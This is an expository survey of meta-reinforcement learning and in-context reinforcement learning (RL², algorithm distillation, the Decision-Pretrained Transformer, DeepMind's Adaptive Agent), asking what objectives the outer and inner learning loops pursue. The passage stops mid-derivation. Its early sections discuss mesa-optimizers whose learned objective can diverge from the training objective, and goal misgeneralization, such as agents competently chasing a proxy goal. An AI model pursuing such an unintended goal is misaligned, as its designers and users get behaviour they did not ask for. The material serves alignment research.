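# Meta-reinforcement learning and in-context reinforcement learning: which objectives the outer and inner learners pursue

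## Two loops of learning and the objectives attached to them

Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) trains a system on many reinforcement learning tasks so that it learns new ones quickly. Reinforcement learning means learning by trial and error from a numerical signal, the reward. In the kind of meta-RL discussed here, the system is a neural network whose weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, stay frozen after training. The network still improves at each new task as it gains experience with that task. One learning process has therefore produced another, and people disagree about whether the second has an objective and, if so, what it is.

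A slot machine with two arms is about the simplest case. In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a small recurrent network, whose activations carry memory from one step to the next, on 20,000 such machines. Each arm paid 1 or nothing, with a probability chosen at random for each machine. The network had 100 pulls per machine, and before each pull it received as input the arm it had last pulled, what that arm had paid, and the number of the pull. The researchers then set the learning rate to zero, which fixed the weights, and tested the network on 300 new machines. On each one, the network tried both arms and came to favor the one that paid better. Because its weights were fixed, it could store what it learned about a machine only in its activations, which the researchers cleared before the next machine.

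A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action. Here the actions are pulling left and pulling right, and the probabilities depend on everything the network has seen on this machine. The *reward* is the number the task returns after an action, and the *return* is the sum of rewards over some stretch of time, usually with later ones discounted, as in r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1. Researchers normally describe a task as a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function. The past affects what happens next only through the current state. A *bandit problem* (from "one-armed bandit") is an MDP whose state never changes, so the learner only has to choose among arms with unknown payouts. The difficulty is deciding how many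 pulls to use for learning the payouts (exploration) before sticking with the arm that seems best (exploitation).

*Partial observability* means that the learner sees only part of the state. A player who knew both arms' odds would pull the better arm all hundred times. Across the whole run of machines, the network's problem is partially observable because the odds are the hidden part of the state, and the network has only past payouts as evidence about them.

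### The outer loop and the inner loop

*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) defines a reinforcement learning algorithm as a function that maps data from a task to a policy. A person normally writes that function, but in meta-RL a slow process called the *outer loop* learns it by changing the network's weights across many tasks. The *inner loop* is the fast adaptation within one task. In the slot machine example, the outer loop was an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that trained the network on 20,000 machines, and the inner loop had a hundred pulls to adapt to each machine with the weights fixed.

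Some meta-RL methods update the weights in the inner loop. In MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), another standard method, the inner loop takes a gradient step, a small change to the weights in the direction that raises the estimated return, and the outer loop tunes the initial weights for that step. We know what MAML's inner loop optimizes because its designers wrote the estimated return into the update rule. When the inner loop runs in a network's activations, its objective is unclear because no one specified it.

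The quantity that the outer loop optimizes is the *meta-training objective*. Beck and colleagues give a general form for it, which in simplified notation reads

J(θ) = E[ G(K) + G(K+1) + … + G(H−1) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, H is the number of runs the network gets at a task (numbered from zero), and G(k) is the return in run k. E is the average over chance events and over tasks drawn from a fixed distribution, the *task prior*. Only runs from K onward count toward the score, so when K is above zero, the network can take risks in the earlier runs without lowering its score. When K is zero, every mistake counts from the first step.

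*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) uses an outer objective that counts the reward from every run. Wang and colleagues proposed essentially the same method at the same time. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced algorithm distillation, which instead trains the network to predict the next action in records of another algorithm's learning. Reward is used only as an input to the network. Both methods produce *in-context reinforcement learning*, in which a network improves at a task by using actions and rewards held in its input or memory, with no change to its weights.

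The founding papers use "trial" and "episode" in opposite senses. From here on, this report uses Duan and colleagues' definitions. An *episode* is one run from a start state to an end state, and a *trial* is the whole time a network spends with one task, possibly many episodes. For example, a hundred pulls on one slot machine make one trial. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team trained a large agent in three-dimensional game worlds and noted that it reversed this naming.

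| Source | One run or pull | Whole time with one task |
|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | episode | trial |
| Beck and colleagues | episode | trial or lifetime |
| Laskin and colleagues | episode | lifetime or learning history |
| Wang and colleagues | trial | episode |
| Adaptive Agents Team | trial | episode |

Both systems keep the network's memory from run to run and clear it only when the task changes. Wang and colleagues describe this as clearing the memory at the start of each "episode", which can confuse readers because Duan uses "episode" for a single run. Clearing the memory before every run would erase what the network had learned about the task.

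### What "the objective" can refer to

With two loops, "the objective" can refer to at least four things. The first is what the designers want, perhaps a network that does well on any slot machine it may meet. The second is the narrower meta-training objective, which is total reward over a trial, averaged over the machines in the task prior. The third is the *in-trial reward*, which the task gives at each step and which the network may receive as an input. The fourth is whatever the trained network pursues, if it pursues anything.

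The role of the in-trial reward is the easiest to mistake. In Wang's setup, the same number goes both into the network and into the algorithm that tunes the weights. Once the weights are frozen, the reward is only an input, like the record of which arm the network last pulled. The network can need that information without having reward as its goal. Wang's network performed at chance without the reward among its inputs. But in another of their bandit tasks, the researchers encoded the reward with a separate slot for each value, so a larger payout did not arrive as a larger number.

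In other settings, a reward in the input can have very little effect. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) gave language models records of their earlier attempts with scores attached. Flipping, randomizing or deleting the scores left the models' improvement almost unchanged. This does not conflict with Wang's result, because Kwon, Koh and colleagues used existing language models without Wang's kind of meta-training. But evidently we can infer little about how a network uses a reward just from its presence in the input.

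*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) provides the vocabulary for describing an objective that a network might have in its own right. The *base objective* is the criterion by which training selects among possible networks. In both RL² and algorithm distillation, this is the meta-training objective. A *mesa-optimizer* is a trained network that itself runs an optimization process, and its *mesa-objective* is the criterion that process uses. The term "mesa-optimizer" refers to the network itself and does not imply a smaller agent inside it. Hubinger and colleagues chose "mesa" (below) as the counterpart of "meta" (above).

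Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer only if it searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented inside it. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the optimizing. Similarly, good play on slot machines doesn't establish whether the player is an optimizer. One network might estimate what each arm will pay and pick the arm with the highest estimate. Another might follow well-tuned rules such as "stay after a win, switch after two losses", and the two could make much the same pulls. Whether RL² yields a mesa-optimizer therefore depends on what its activations compute.

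The *behavioral objective*, by contrast, is the objective a system appears to pursue, judged from its behavior alone. Hubinger and colleagues define it as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed actions, would recover. Every system has a behavioral objective in this sense, even a brick or a bottle cap, though the bottle cap's is just "behave like a bottle cap". Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) note in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the same observed actions can fit more than one reward function. A reviewer of *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, a later post that tries to clarify these definitions, also objects that it is far from clear what "perfect" inverse reinforcement learning would be. Still, the behavioral objective is the only one of these objectives that an observer can test without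 examining the network's internals.

A mesa-objective can differ from the base objective without the difference showing up in training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching the door in mazes where every door happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in these mazes, so training cannot distinguish between them. If the agent later encounters blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it may head for either, or fail to do anything sensible.

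### Goal misgeneralization and loss of competence

*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in new conditions, even though the feedback in training was correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a single agent to show how this differs from a loss of competence. The agent had to visit colored spheres in an order it did not know. During training, an expert bot visited them in the right order, so following the bot earned reward. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it lost competence and got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that took a wrong order, the agent skillfully followed it past every obstacle and collected repeated penalties, even though its observations included past reward. It scored well below zero, whereas an agent moving at random would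 usually have scored 0 or 1.

Researchers define goal misgeneralization in slightly different ways. For Langosco and colleagues, it occurs when a policy earns low reward in a new environment and its actions are better modeled as those of a reward-seeking agent than as those of a goalless device. In their best-known case, an agent was trained on levels of the video game CoinRun in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Shah and colleagues also require that the system still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would bring out the ability. This requirement seems sensible, since without it some losses of ability would count as wrong goals. Neither definition depends on the network's internals, and Shah and colleagues say explicitly that theirs requires no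 internal representation of a goal.

Even correct feedback can fail to prevent goal misgeneralization when too few training situations distinguish the true goal from another goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this for a "proxy goal", one that calls for the same behavior as the true goal in most training situations. Let α be the share of training situations in which the two goals call for clearly different behavior, and let ε be how far short of the best possible return training may stop, with returns scaled from 0 to 1. If α is no greater than ε, some policy that passes as near-optimal in training will pursue the proxy in deployment. The theorem shows that such a policy exists but doesn't establish which policy a real network tends to learn. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2%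 of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior.

Agents can also behave consistently in new conditions. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach particular objects, then offered them pairs of objects in new combinations. In about 90% of held-out pairs, a single score per object correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often. This supports attributing a stable behavioral objective to the agents. It is much weaker evidence of a mesa-objective, because a network that had learned an attraction to certain shapes, without any internal search, could produce the same ranking.

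### Where the views divide

Researchers agree that the slot-machine network gets better at a new machine and on what criterion its outer loop used, but they disagree about what process in the network produces the improvement. Wang and colleagues describe the trained network as implementing a "free-standing" reinforcement learning procedure. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) goes further and presents some such process in the forward pass, the computation that leads from input to action, as the only plausible explanation for improvement on tasks very different from those in training. In *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Moeini, Wang and colleagues call the same idea a hypothesis. They also report a rival explanation for early systems such as RL², which is that the network identifies which of its training tasks the new one resembles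 and acts as it would on that task.

Settling that question would still leave open whether the inner loop has an objective of its own. Moeini and colleagues use "reinforcement learning algorithm" broadly enough to include imitation learning, so a network could run such an algorithm in its forward pass without representing reward as a thing to maximize. A network that weighs each possible pull by its predicted payoff has its own criterion, but a network can also act without one by recognizing the type of machine and playing the matching response.

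## How RL² trains a network to learn within a trial

Duan and colleagues chose RL²'s outer objective, a network with memory and the network's inputs, and let training produce the inner learning algorithm. They wanted agents that learn faster. Deep reinforcement learning needed the equivalent of about 40 days of nonstop play to master an Atari game, while a human tester needed two hours. Duan and colleagues attributed the gap largely to the human's prior knowledge. Bayesian methods can supply such knowledge, but the exact calculations are feasible only in the simplest problems. RL² instead trains a network on many tasks drawn from a prior distribution, so that the network learns the prior from experience.

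### The training procedure

Training repeats a cycle:

1. The training program draws a task from the task prior. It only needs to be able to sample tasks, so no one has to write the prior down as a formula.
2. The network begins the trial with a blank hidden state (the activations that serve as its memory). At each step it receives the task's current state, its own last action, the last reward and a termination flag, which is 1 if an episode has just ended and 0 otherwise. It then computes a new hidden state and a probability for each action.
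3. When an episode ends, the task returns to a start state but the hidden state carries over. After a set number of episodes the trial ends, and the program clears the hidden state and draws another task.
4. After a large batch of experience, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the discounted reward over whole trials.

Write h for the hidden state, s for the task's state, a for the action, r for the reward and d for the termination flag. At step t the network computes

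hₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ₋₁, **rₜ₋₁**, dₜ₋₁)

and draws the action aₜ from π(· | hₜ₊₁). The outer loop adjusts the weights θ, which determine both f and π, to raise

J(θ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ **rₜ** ]

Here t counts steps across the whole trial and does not reset when a new episode starts. As before, E is the average over chance and tasks.

The bold terms mark the two places where reward enters. Suppose the network pulls the left arm of a slot machine and gets a reward of 1. That reward is part of the next input and changes the hidden state, an effect that lasts until the end of the trial at most. It is also part of the sum in J, so it shifts the weights slightly and affects behavior on every later task.

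Because t doesn't restart between episodes, a reward in the second episode can reinforce an action the network took in the first. J has no separate term for exploring or identifying the task, so these activities increase J only if they lead to more reward later in the trial. But different tasks call for different actions, so a network that behaves the same way on all of them will score poorly. Training therefore favors networks that use their experience.

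An ordinary algorithm can run the outer loop because a whole trial is equivalent to one long episode of a single partially observable problem in which the task's identity is hidden. Beck and colleagues note that this problem is unusual because its observations have to include the reward, since the reward function is one of the things the learner doesn't know. Duan and colleagues trace the idea to the control theorist Feldbaum, who saw in 1960 that dynamic programming could solve such problems in principle but usually not in practice. RL² instead searches for an approximate solution by trial and error.

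### A "second, quite separate" procedure

Wang and colleagues, who developed the method in parallel at DeepMind, built on 2001 work by Hochreiter and colleagues. That earlier work trained recurrent networks on series of supervised problems and gave the network, at each step, the correct answer from the previous step. Wang and colleagues replaced the correct answer with the last action and its reward. They also used a different type of recurrent network and a different outer algorithm from Duan's, so the effect doesn't depend on those choices.

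They made the stronger claim that the network's dynamics "implement a second, quite separate RL procedure", which can differ from the outer algorithm in arbitrary ways. One of their experiments tested this with slot machines whose odds changed during the trial, quickly on some machines and slowly on others. A good player should give recent payouts more weight when the odds change quickly. They fitted the network's choices with the Rescorla-Wagner model from animal psychology, in which an estimate moves toward each new payout by some fraction, the learning rate. The best fit used a varying learning rate, which was higher on the fast-changing machines.

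The network's weights were frozen at the time, so this adjustable learning rate did not belong to the outer algorithm. This supports the claim that the inner learning procedure is separate from the outer one. It is weaker evidence of how the inner procedure works, because a model can fit a network's choices without matching its computations. The fit improved further when the researchers allowed for some unexplained choices, which suggested to them that the network was not running exactly the Rescorla-Wagner rule.

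### The founding results

Slot machines made a good first test because strong hand-designed algorithms already existed for them. Thompson sampling draws a plausible payout rate for each arm from its current beliefs and pulls the arm with the highest draw. UCB1 adds a bonus to arms it has rarely pulled. The Gittins index gives each arm a score based on that arm's own record, and always pulling the arm with the highest score is Bayes-optimal if the pulls go on forever and later rewards are discounted. (A Bayes-optimal policy has the highest expected return when tasks come from a given prior and the current task is unknown.) Duan and colleagues gave the Bayesian methods the true prior and tuned the adjustable methods separately for each setting. These are some of their average total rewards over 1,000 machines:

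| Arms | Pulls | Random | Greedy | Thompson | UCB1 | Gittins | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 77.1 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 | 100 | 49.8 | 78.0 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 402.8 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

In short trials, RL² performed about as well as the best methods. It sometimes slightly outperformed the Gittins index, which Duan and colleagues computed approximately and which isn't designed for a fixed number of pulls. But with 50 arms and 500 pulls, it scored clearly lower than the Gittins index, 438.9 against 463.7. Its improvement over random play was about 88% as large as the index's.

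Duan and colleagues then tested whether the network could play better. They trained the same architecture to imitate records of the Gittins index strategy, and it performed as well as that strategy. So weights for a better inner loop existed, but the outer loop had not found them. They concluded that better outer algorithms could help.

A second possible cause, which they don't discuss, is the objective. They trained with a discount of 0.99 per step but scored the network on undiscounted reward. At that discount, a reward 100 pulls away counts for about 37% of an immediate one, and a reward 400 pulls away for less than 2%. Carefully exploring 50 arms increases reward late in the trial, so J may have undervalued it. The imitation test rules out a lack of capacity but can't distinguish a weak optimizer from a slightly wrong objective. Either way, we can't assume that a network trained on J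 behaves as the best policy for J would, let alone as the designers hoped.

Wang and colleagues measured regret, the expected reward lost by pulling the worse arm, on their two-armed slot machines. Their network had less regret than Thompson sampling or UCB and more than the Gittins index. This result is an average over the best five of 100 hyperparameter settings, so it describes a well-tuned network rather than a typical one. They chose the five settings on half of the test machines and scored them on the other half.

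Duan and colleagues also tested RL² on problems where choices affect later states, using random decision processes with ten states, five actions and ten-step episodes. With only ten episodes per trial, RL² earned 156.2 on average, while the best hand-designed algorithm earned 150.2. RL² kept a small lead at 50 episodes but was behind by 75. At 100, it earned 1,913.7, compared with 1,973.9 for an optimistic variant of posterior sampling, which extends Thompson sampling to decision processes. Duan and colleagues suggest that ten episodes are too few to learn how such a process works, and that RL² did well by settling on a decent course of action sooner. They think longer trials make the outer loop's problem harder.

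These tasks had little structure for a network to exploit. Wang and colleagues were more interested in tasks with a shared pattern, and took one from Harlow's 1949 experiments on monkeys. Harlow showed a monkey two unfamiliar objects, one of which covered some food. The same object hid the food every time, whichever side it was on, until Harlow replaced both objects with new ones. After enough practice, the monkeys had to guess only on their first choice between two new objects, and from then on they picked the right one.

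Wang's network saw a simulated screen as raw pixels and could turn its view left or right. It first had to center its view on a cross, for a small reward. Two photographs then appeared, and the network chose one by centering its view on it. The correct photograph gave a reward of 1 and the other gave −1. The same photograph stayed correct for the whole trial of up to ten choices, but the photographs switched sides at random. The researchers tested the network on photographs it had not seen in training. Successful networks chose correctly from the second choice on, whether or not their first guess had been right.

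The outer loop needed many thousands of trials to produce this, so the inner loop learns far faster than the outer loop does. As with the slot machines, good choices reveal little about how the inner loop works, because a simple rule of repeating what earned a point and avoiding what lost one would also produce them. Even with the best settings, only 43% of training runs with a two-layer recurrent network reached top performance, and 26% with a single layer. With the same objective and task prior, the quality of the inner loop varied widely depending on the random seed.

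### Scaling up to the Adaptive Agent

Success on small problems didn't carry over easily to complex ones. In 2021, DeepMind researchers tested a small transformer, a network that uses attention to draw directly on its past inputs, on simulated chemistry puzzles. It did only marginally better than a random heuristic. Two years later, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* described a much larger effort, the Adaptive Agent (AdA).

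AdA sees its game worlds in first person. In one task it has to hold a black cube, but none exists at the start. One hidden rule turns a certain pair of objects into the cube, and another destroys objects the agent needs, so AdA has to experiment. The task space contains more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks, from which the team sampled a pool of 25 billion. During training, each trial had one to six episodes of 10 to 40 seconds. As in RL², the inputs included the last action and reward, and discounting continued across episode boundaries. AdA also received the number of episodes left.

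To make this work, the team changed both the network architecture and the selection of training tasks. A plain recurrent network could not adapt in these worlds. Adding attention recovered most of the lost performance, and a transformer did best. Most random tasks were too easy or too hard to learn from, so the team's preferred method kept an archive of tasks on which the agent seemed to fall furthest short of what it could achieve, and trained on those. This strongly outperformed random sampling. It also meant that the average in J ran over a selection of tasks that shifted as the agent improved, rather than over a fixed prior.

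The largest networks also needed a teacher, which was a smaller agent trained beforehand. For the first four billion steps, an extra term in the training loss pulled AdA's action probabilities toward the teacher's. A transformer with 265 million parameters did much worse than one with 23 million without this term, but clearly better with it.

AdA's outer algorithm, Muesli, also trained the network to predict values, actions and rewards up to four steps ahead, so reward has a third role in AdA, as a prediction target. AdA's meta-training objective therefore combines reward over the trial, prediction, and imitation early in training. This makes it harder to say what it would mean for AdA's inner loop to share the outer objective. For example, if AdA turns out to represent upcoming reward internally, the prediction targets may be the reason.

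When AdA was given more episodes, its score in the last episode rose on over 80% of 1,000 tasks that it had not trained on. On 30 hand-designed tasks, AdA and a pool of 100 human players improved at a similar pace, although lag in the game may have held the humans back. Humans could solve a few tasks that AdA could not. One of these required using one object to move another, which rarely came up in AdA's training.

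Performance rose with the size of the transformer, from 6 million to 265 million parameters, and with the length of its memory. The gains were larger when the agent had more episodes, so scale improved adaptation more than it improved first attempts. Training on a pool of 25 billion tasks also gave better results than training on 200 million, especially for the larger network. The largest network did not always perform best for a given amount of computation. Training the main single-player agent took about five weeks on 64 specialized chips.

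Trial length had a particularly direct effect on the inner loop. Agents trained on at most six episodes per trial stopped improving after about 13 episodes. Raising the training maximum to 24 considerably improved performance in later episodes. A longer memory helped only when training trials were also longer. So even when an inner loop adapts to thousands of new tasks, how long it keeps learning can depend on the length of the trials used in outer-loop training.

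### Where memory-based meta-RL stands

Transformers have become more common in meta-RL since then, according to *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025). They can look up a particular past event instead of relying on what a hidden state has retained. In a standard transformer, however, computation grows with the square of the length of the record, so long trials require a lot of compute.

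Long trials remain difficult in other ways. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) reviews tests on simulated robots in which the performance of RL² rises slightly at first and then hardly at all. *RL³* (Bhatia, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2025) tests a version of RL² with a transformer and a newer outer algorithm on Duan's random decision processes. As trials grew longer than 500 steps, this version earned a smaller share of the reward that an agent with full knowledge of the task would get. Duan and colleagues had found the same weakness in 2016, and the newer components did not remove it.

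One remedy is to make part of the inner loop explicit. VariBAD, which Hoppmann and Scholz treat as a milestone between RL² and AdA, has a separate component that turns experience into a probability distribution over what the current task might be. The policy uses that distribution to choose actions. Bhatia and colleagues run a conventional algorithm during the trial to estimate how much reward each action will lead to, and the network receives these estimates as extra inputs. Their hybrid continued to improve in long trials. The estimates have a clear objective, but nothing requires the network to use them, so the objective of the whole inner loop is still unspecified.

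A more recent system puts an optimization process inside the memory itself. Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *METTA*, keep the RL² inputs but store each episode in a small model whose own "fast" weights change at every step, even during testing. The other weights stay frozen. Each change is a gradient step that reduces

½ ‖ f(k) − v ‖²

where k and v are two learned encodings of the current input and f is the small model, which has to produce v when given k. A summary of each finished episode remains available in later ones. The cost of processing an episode grows only in proportion to its length, and the system succeeded more than 50% of the time on families of simulated robot-arm tasks that it had not met in training.

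METTA's inner loop thus contains an optimizer whose known objective is accurate recall, and reward appears only as part of what the memory stores. How the agent uses its memories depends on the slow weights, which the outer loop trained for reward. Finding an optimizer inside a network would therefore not by itself show that the network as a whole optimizes reward within a trial.

In another branch of meta-RL, the outer loop learns one piece of a conventional algorithm, and researchers can write down some or all of the inner objective. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares ways to learn such pieces. One example, Learned Policy Optimisation, learns only a penalty on large changes to the policy. Each inner update looks for a policy with a high expected advantage (how much better its actions do than the current policy's average)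 minus this penalty. People wrote the advantage term, so the inner loop clearly seeks reward, subject to the learned penalty. Other methods in this branch are harder to interpret. Learned Policy Gradient replaces the update rule with a recurrent network that receives reward as one of several inputs. Goldie and colleagues tried to translate learned algorithms into readable formulas, but this worked poorly for recurrent algorithms and those with many inputs.

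## How algorithm distillation trains a network to imitate a learner

In algorithm distillation, Laskin and colleagues trained a transformer only to predict the next action of a reinforcement learning algorithm that was still learning. Unlike RL², this method never scores the network on reward in the outer loop, yet on new tasks the transformer earned more reward from one episode to the next.

### The training procedure

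The method has four steps:

1. Run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, the *source algorithm*, from scratch on each of many tasks.
2. Save each run whole, from the first clumsy episodes to the last skilled ones. The resulting sequence of observations, actions and rewards is a *learning history*.
3. Train one transformer to predict each action in these histories from what came before it, using stretches that span several episodes.
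4. Freeze the weights and give the transformer a new task and an empty context. It draws an action from its own predictions, adds the action and its result to the context, and repeats. Once the context is full, the oldest steps drop out.

The outer loop in step 3 adjusts the weights θ to reduce

L(θ) = − Σₙ Σₜ log P_θ( aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ )

where n runs over the learning histories and t over the steps in each. In history n, aₜ is the action the source algorithm took at step t, oₜ is what it observed just before, and hₜ₋₁ is the record of earlier observations, actions and rewards. If the transformer gives the recorded action a probability of 0.5, that step adds about 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9, it adds about 0.11.

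Reward appears only as information inside h. If the source algorithm pulled the worse arm of a slot machine on its twelfth try, the transformer's loss is lower if it predicted that pull than if it favored the better arm. Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), in *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba*, point out that this departs from the usual return-maximizing objective of meta-RL. Reward still shaped the histories, because the source algorithm pursued it. But training with the same loss on histories of an algorithm that gets steadily worse would presumably produce a network that does the same.

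### Why predicting a learner produces learning

In Dark Room, one of Laskin's test tasks, the agent moves around a 9 × 9 grid with a hidden goal and sees only its own coordinates. Each episode lasts 20 steps, and the agent earns 1 for every step it spends on the goal. Early in a learning history, the agent trained by the source algorithm wanders. After it has found the goal a few times, it heads there more often and more directly. At most points in the history, the next action therefore comes from a slightly better policy than the one that produced the preceding episodes. To predict that action well, the transformer has to infer how the learner has been behaving and how recent rewards will change its behavior.

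On a new task, the context contains the transformer's own earlier behavior. The transformer predicts the action a slightly improved learner would take next, and that action is executed. The better behavior is then added to the context, where later predictions improve on it.

With a short context, the network does not learn to imitate the learner's improvement. The learner's policy hardly changes within a few steps, so the network can predict those steps well by treating the policy as fixed. When Laskin and colleagues varied the context length in a gridworld, in-context learning began to appear with a context of about one episode, and near-optimal learning required two to four episodes of context.

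A long context isn't enough either. The researchers also trained a baseline called *expert distillation*, which used the same transformer and the same long contexts but learned from records of agents that had already finished learning. It failed to learn in most of the environments. In another test, they filled the context with the behavior of half-trained agents before letting each network act. Expert distillation roughly maintained the performance it was shown, while algorithm distillation improved on it until it was nearly optimal. Whether a network sought more reward within a trial depended on whether its training data showed agents improving. We can't predict this from the outer objective alone, because both networks had the same form of loss.

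The number of training tasks matters too. In Dark Key-to-Door, the agent has to find an invisible key and then an invisible door, and their possible locations give 6,561 tasks. Networks trained on 18 or fewer of these tasks showed no in-context learning on new ones. Those trained on 37 to 151 showed some, and those trained on 1,212 and 2,424 did best. With only a few tasks, a network can presumably predict well by memorizing where the keys and doors are.

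The loss is also a poor indicator of success. Zisman, Nikulin and colleagues (2024) note in *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* that it is hard to predict from the loss when in-context learning will emerge, and that the ability can fade with further training. So a network may score well on the meta-training objective without containing the inner learner its designers wanted.

### A copy that learns faster than its source

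Laskin and colleagues tested the method on ten-armed bandits, Dark Room, a larger and harder Dark Room, Dark Key-to-Door, and a three-dimensional water maze with pixel observations. The source algorithms were UCB for the bandits and two standard deep reinforcement learning methods, A3C and DQN, for the rest. They used RL² as an approximate upper bound because it could interact with the tasks during training, whereas the distilled network was trained only on recordings. Algorithm distillation matched RL²'s final performance in the gridworlds and came within 13% of it in the water maze.

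The transformer also needed much less experience on a new task than its source algorithm did. Laskin and colleagues attribute this to how they recorded or edited the source algorithm's histories, so it need not mean that the network had discovered a better way to pursue reward. Their A3C runs used 100 parallel actors that all contributed to one shared policy, but they saved each actor's history separately. Each history therefore shows a policy improving from 100 actors' experience, though it contains only one actor's episodes. In a second experiment, they used a single actor but kept only every tenth episode, which cut 2,000 episodes to 200. The transformer again learned much faster than its source. The source algorithms still reached slightly higher final performance.

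A network trained to imitate a learner can also inherit its weaknesses. Son, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning*, observe that source algorithms change their policies gradually, sometimes by design. These algorithms may repeat poor actions for a while after finding something better, and a network that imitates them faithfully does the same. Son and colleagues therefore also trained the transformer to predict the next observation, the reward and the remaining return. During a trial, their system proposes several actions, simulates what would follow, and takes the first action of the plan with the highest predicted return. It needed significantly fewer interactions with the environment than plain algorithm distillation. The system searches for high-scoring plans, as Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer requires,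 but people wrote the search and its criterion. The gain from adding this search suggests that imitation alone had not taught the network to pursue reward as effectively.

### The Decision-Pretrained Transformer

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, keep the supervised training but change what the network predicts. For each training example, they draw a task, a set D of recorded interactions with it, and a state s. The network receives D and s and must predict the optimal action a* in s. The actions recorded in D can be quite bad, even random. The loss is −log M(a* | s, D), summed over shorter and longer portions of D, where M(a* | s, D) is the probability the network gives a*.

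On a new task, D starts empty. The network draws actions from its predicted probabilities, and its experience goes into D after each episode. Although no one trained it to explore, it did about as well as UCB and Thompson sampling on five-armed bandits.

The reason is that the training examples include many tasks that could have produced the same record D. The best possible prediction is an average over those tasks,

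M(a | s, D) = Σ_τ P(τ | D) · π*_τ(a | s)

where τ is a task, P(τ | D) is its probability given the record, and π*_τ is the optimal policy for it. Suppose that after a few pulls on a two-armed machine, there is a 70% chance that the left arm is better. Then "left" was the correct label in 70% of the training examples with that record, and the network should give it a probability of 0.7. Drawing an action from this prediction amounts to drawing a task from the posterior (the probabilities of the tasks given the evidence) and playing the best action for it. This is Thompson sampling, or posterior sampling in its general form. As evidence builds up, the predictions sharpen and exploration fades.

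Lee and colleagues prove the equivalence assuming that the network fits its training distribution exactly. For tasks with several steps, their proof also requires a modified network that receives the states and actions so far in the current episode, so that all its actions in that episode are based on the same guess about the task. The version they tested is an approximation.

The change of target made a clear difference in their version of Dark Room. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer achieved an average return of 61.5 when given random interactions that averaged 1.1. Algorithm distillation did worse with such data because it learns to produce a better policy than the one in its context, but not necessarily the best one. The drawback of the new target is that training requires optimal actions, though Lee and colleagues found that actions from a trained agent worked nearly as well.

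*Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) treats this method as a special case of a scheme in which one algorithm gathers the context and another, the expert, supplies the actions to predict. In algorithm distillation, the source algorithm plays both parts. The three methods compare as follows:

| Method | Outer objective | Role of in-trial reward | Source of exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL² | Total discounted reward over a trial | Input to the network, and the quantity the outer loop maximizes | Outer loop reinforces exploration that pays off later in the trial |
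| Algorithm distillation | Accuracy in predicting a learner's next action | Input only; the source algorithm had used it to learn | Copied from the learning histories |
| Decision-Pretrained Transformer | Accuracy in predicting the optimal action | Input only; it also determines which action counts as optimal | Random draws from uncertain predictions |

In *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026) argue that algorithm distillation performs posterior sampling too. In their derivation, an ideal network infers the task from the history and then acts as the source algorithm would on that task. But they define the source algorithm as a rule that picks actions from the history alone. Given the full history, this rule acts the same way whatever the task is, so the network only has to copy it. Inferring the task helps when the source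 algorithm had information missing from the network's context, such as the nine episodes in ten that Laskin and colleagues removed.

### Imitating an actor who knew more

Missing information of this kind can also lead an imitator to draw false conclusions from its own actions. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, give an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it, so in the records the opened box always contains the prize. An imitator trained on these records doesn't know where the prize is and has to guess. After choosing a box, it treats the choice as if the expert had made it and predicts a prize with certainty, although the correct probability is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*.

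Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o the outcome. The imitator's mistake is to use the first of these formulas in place of the second:

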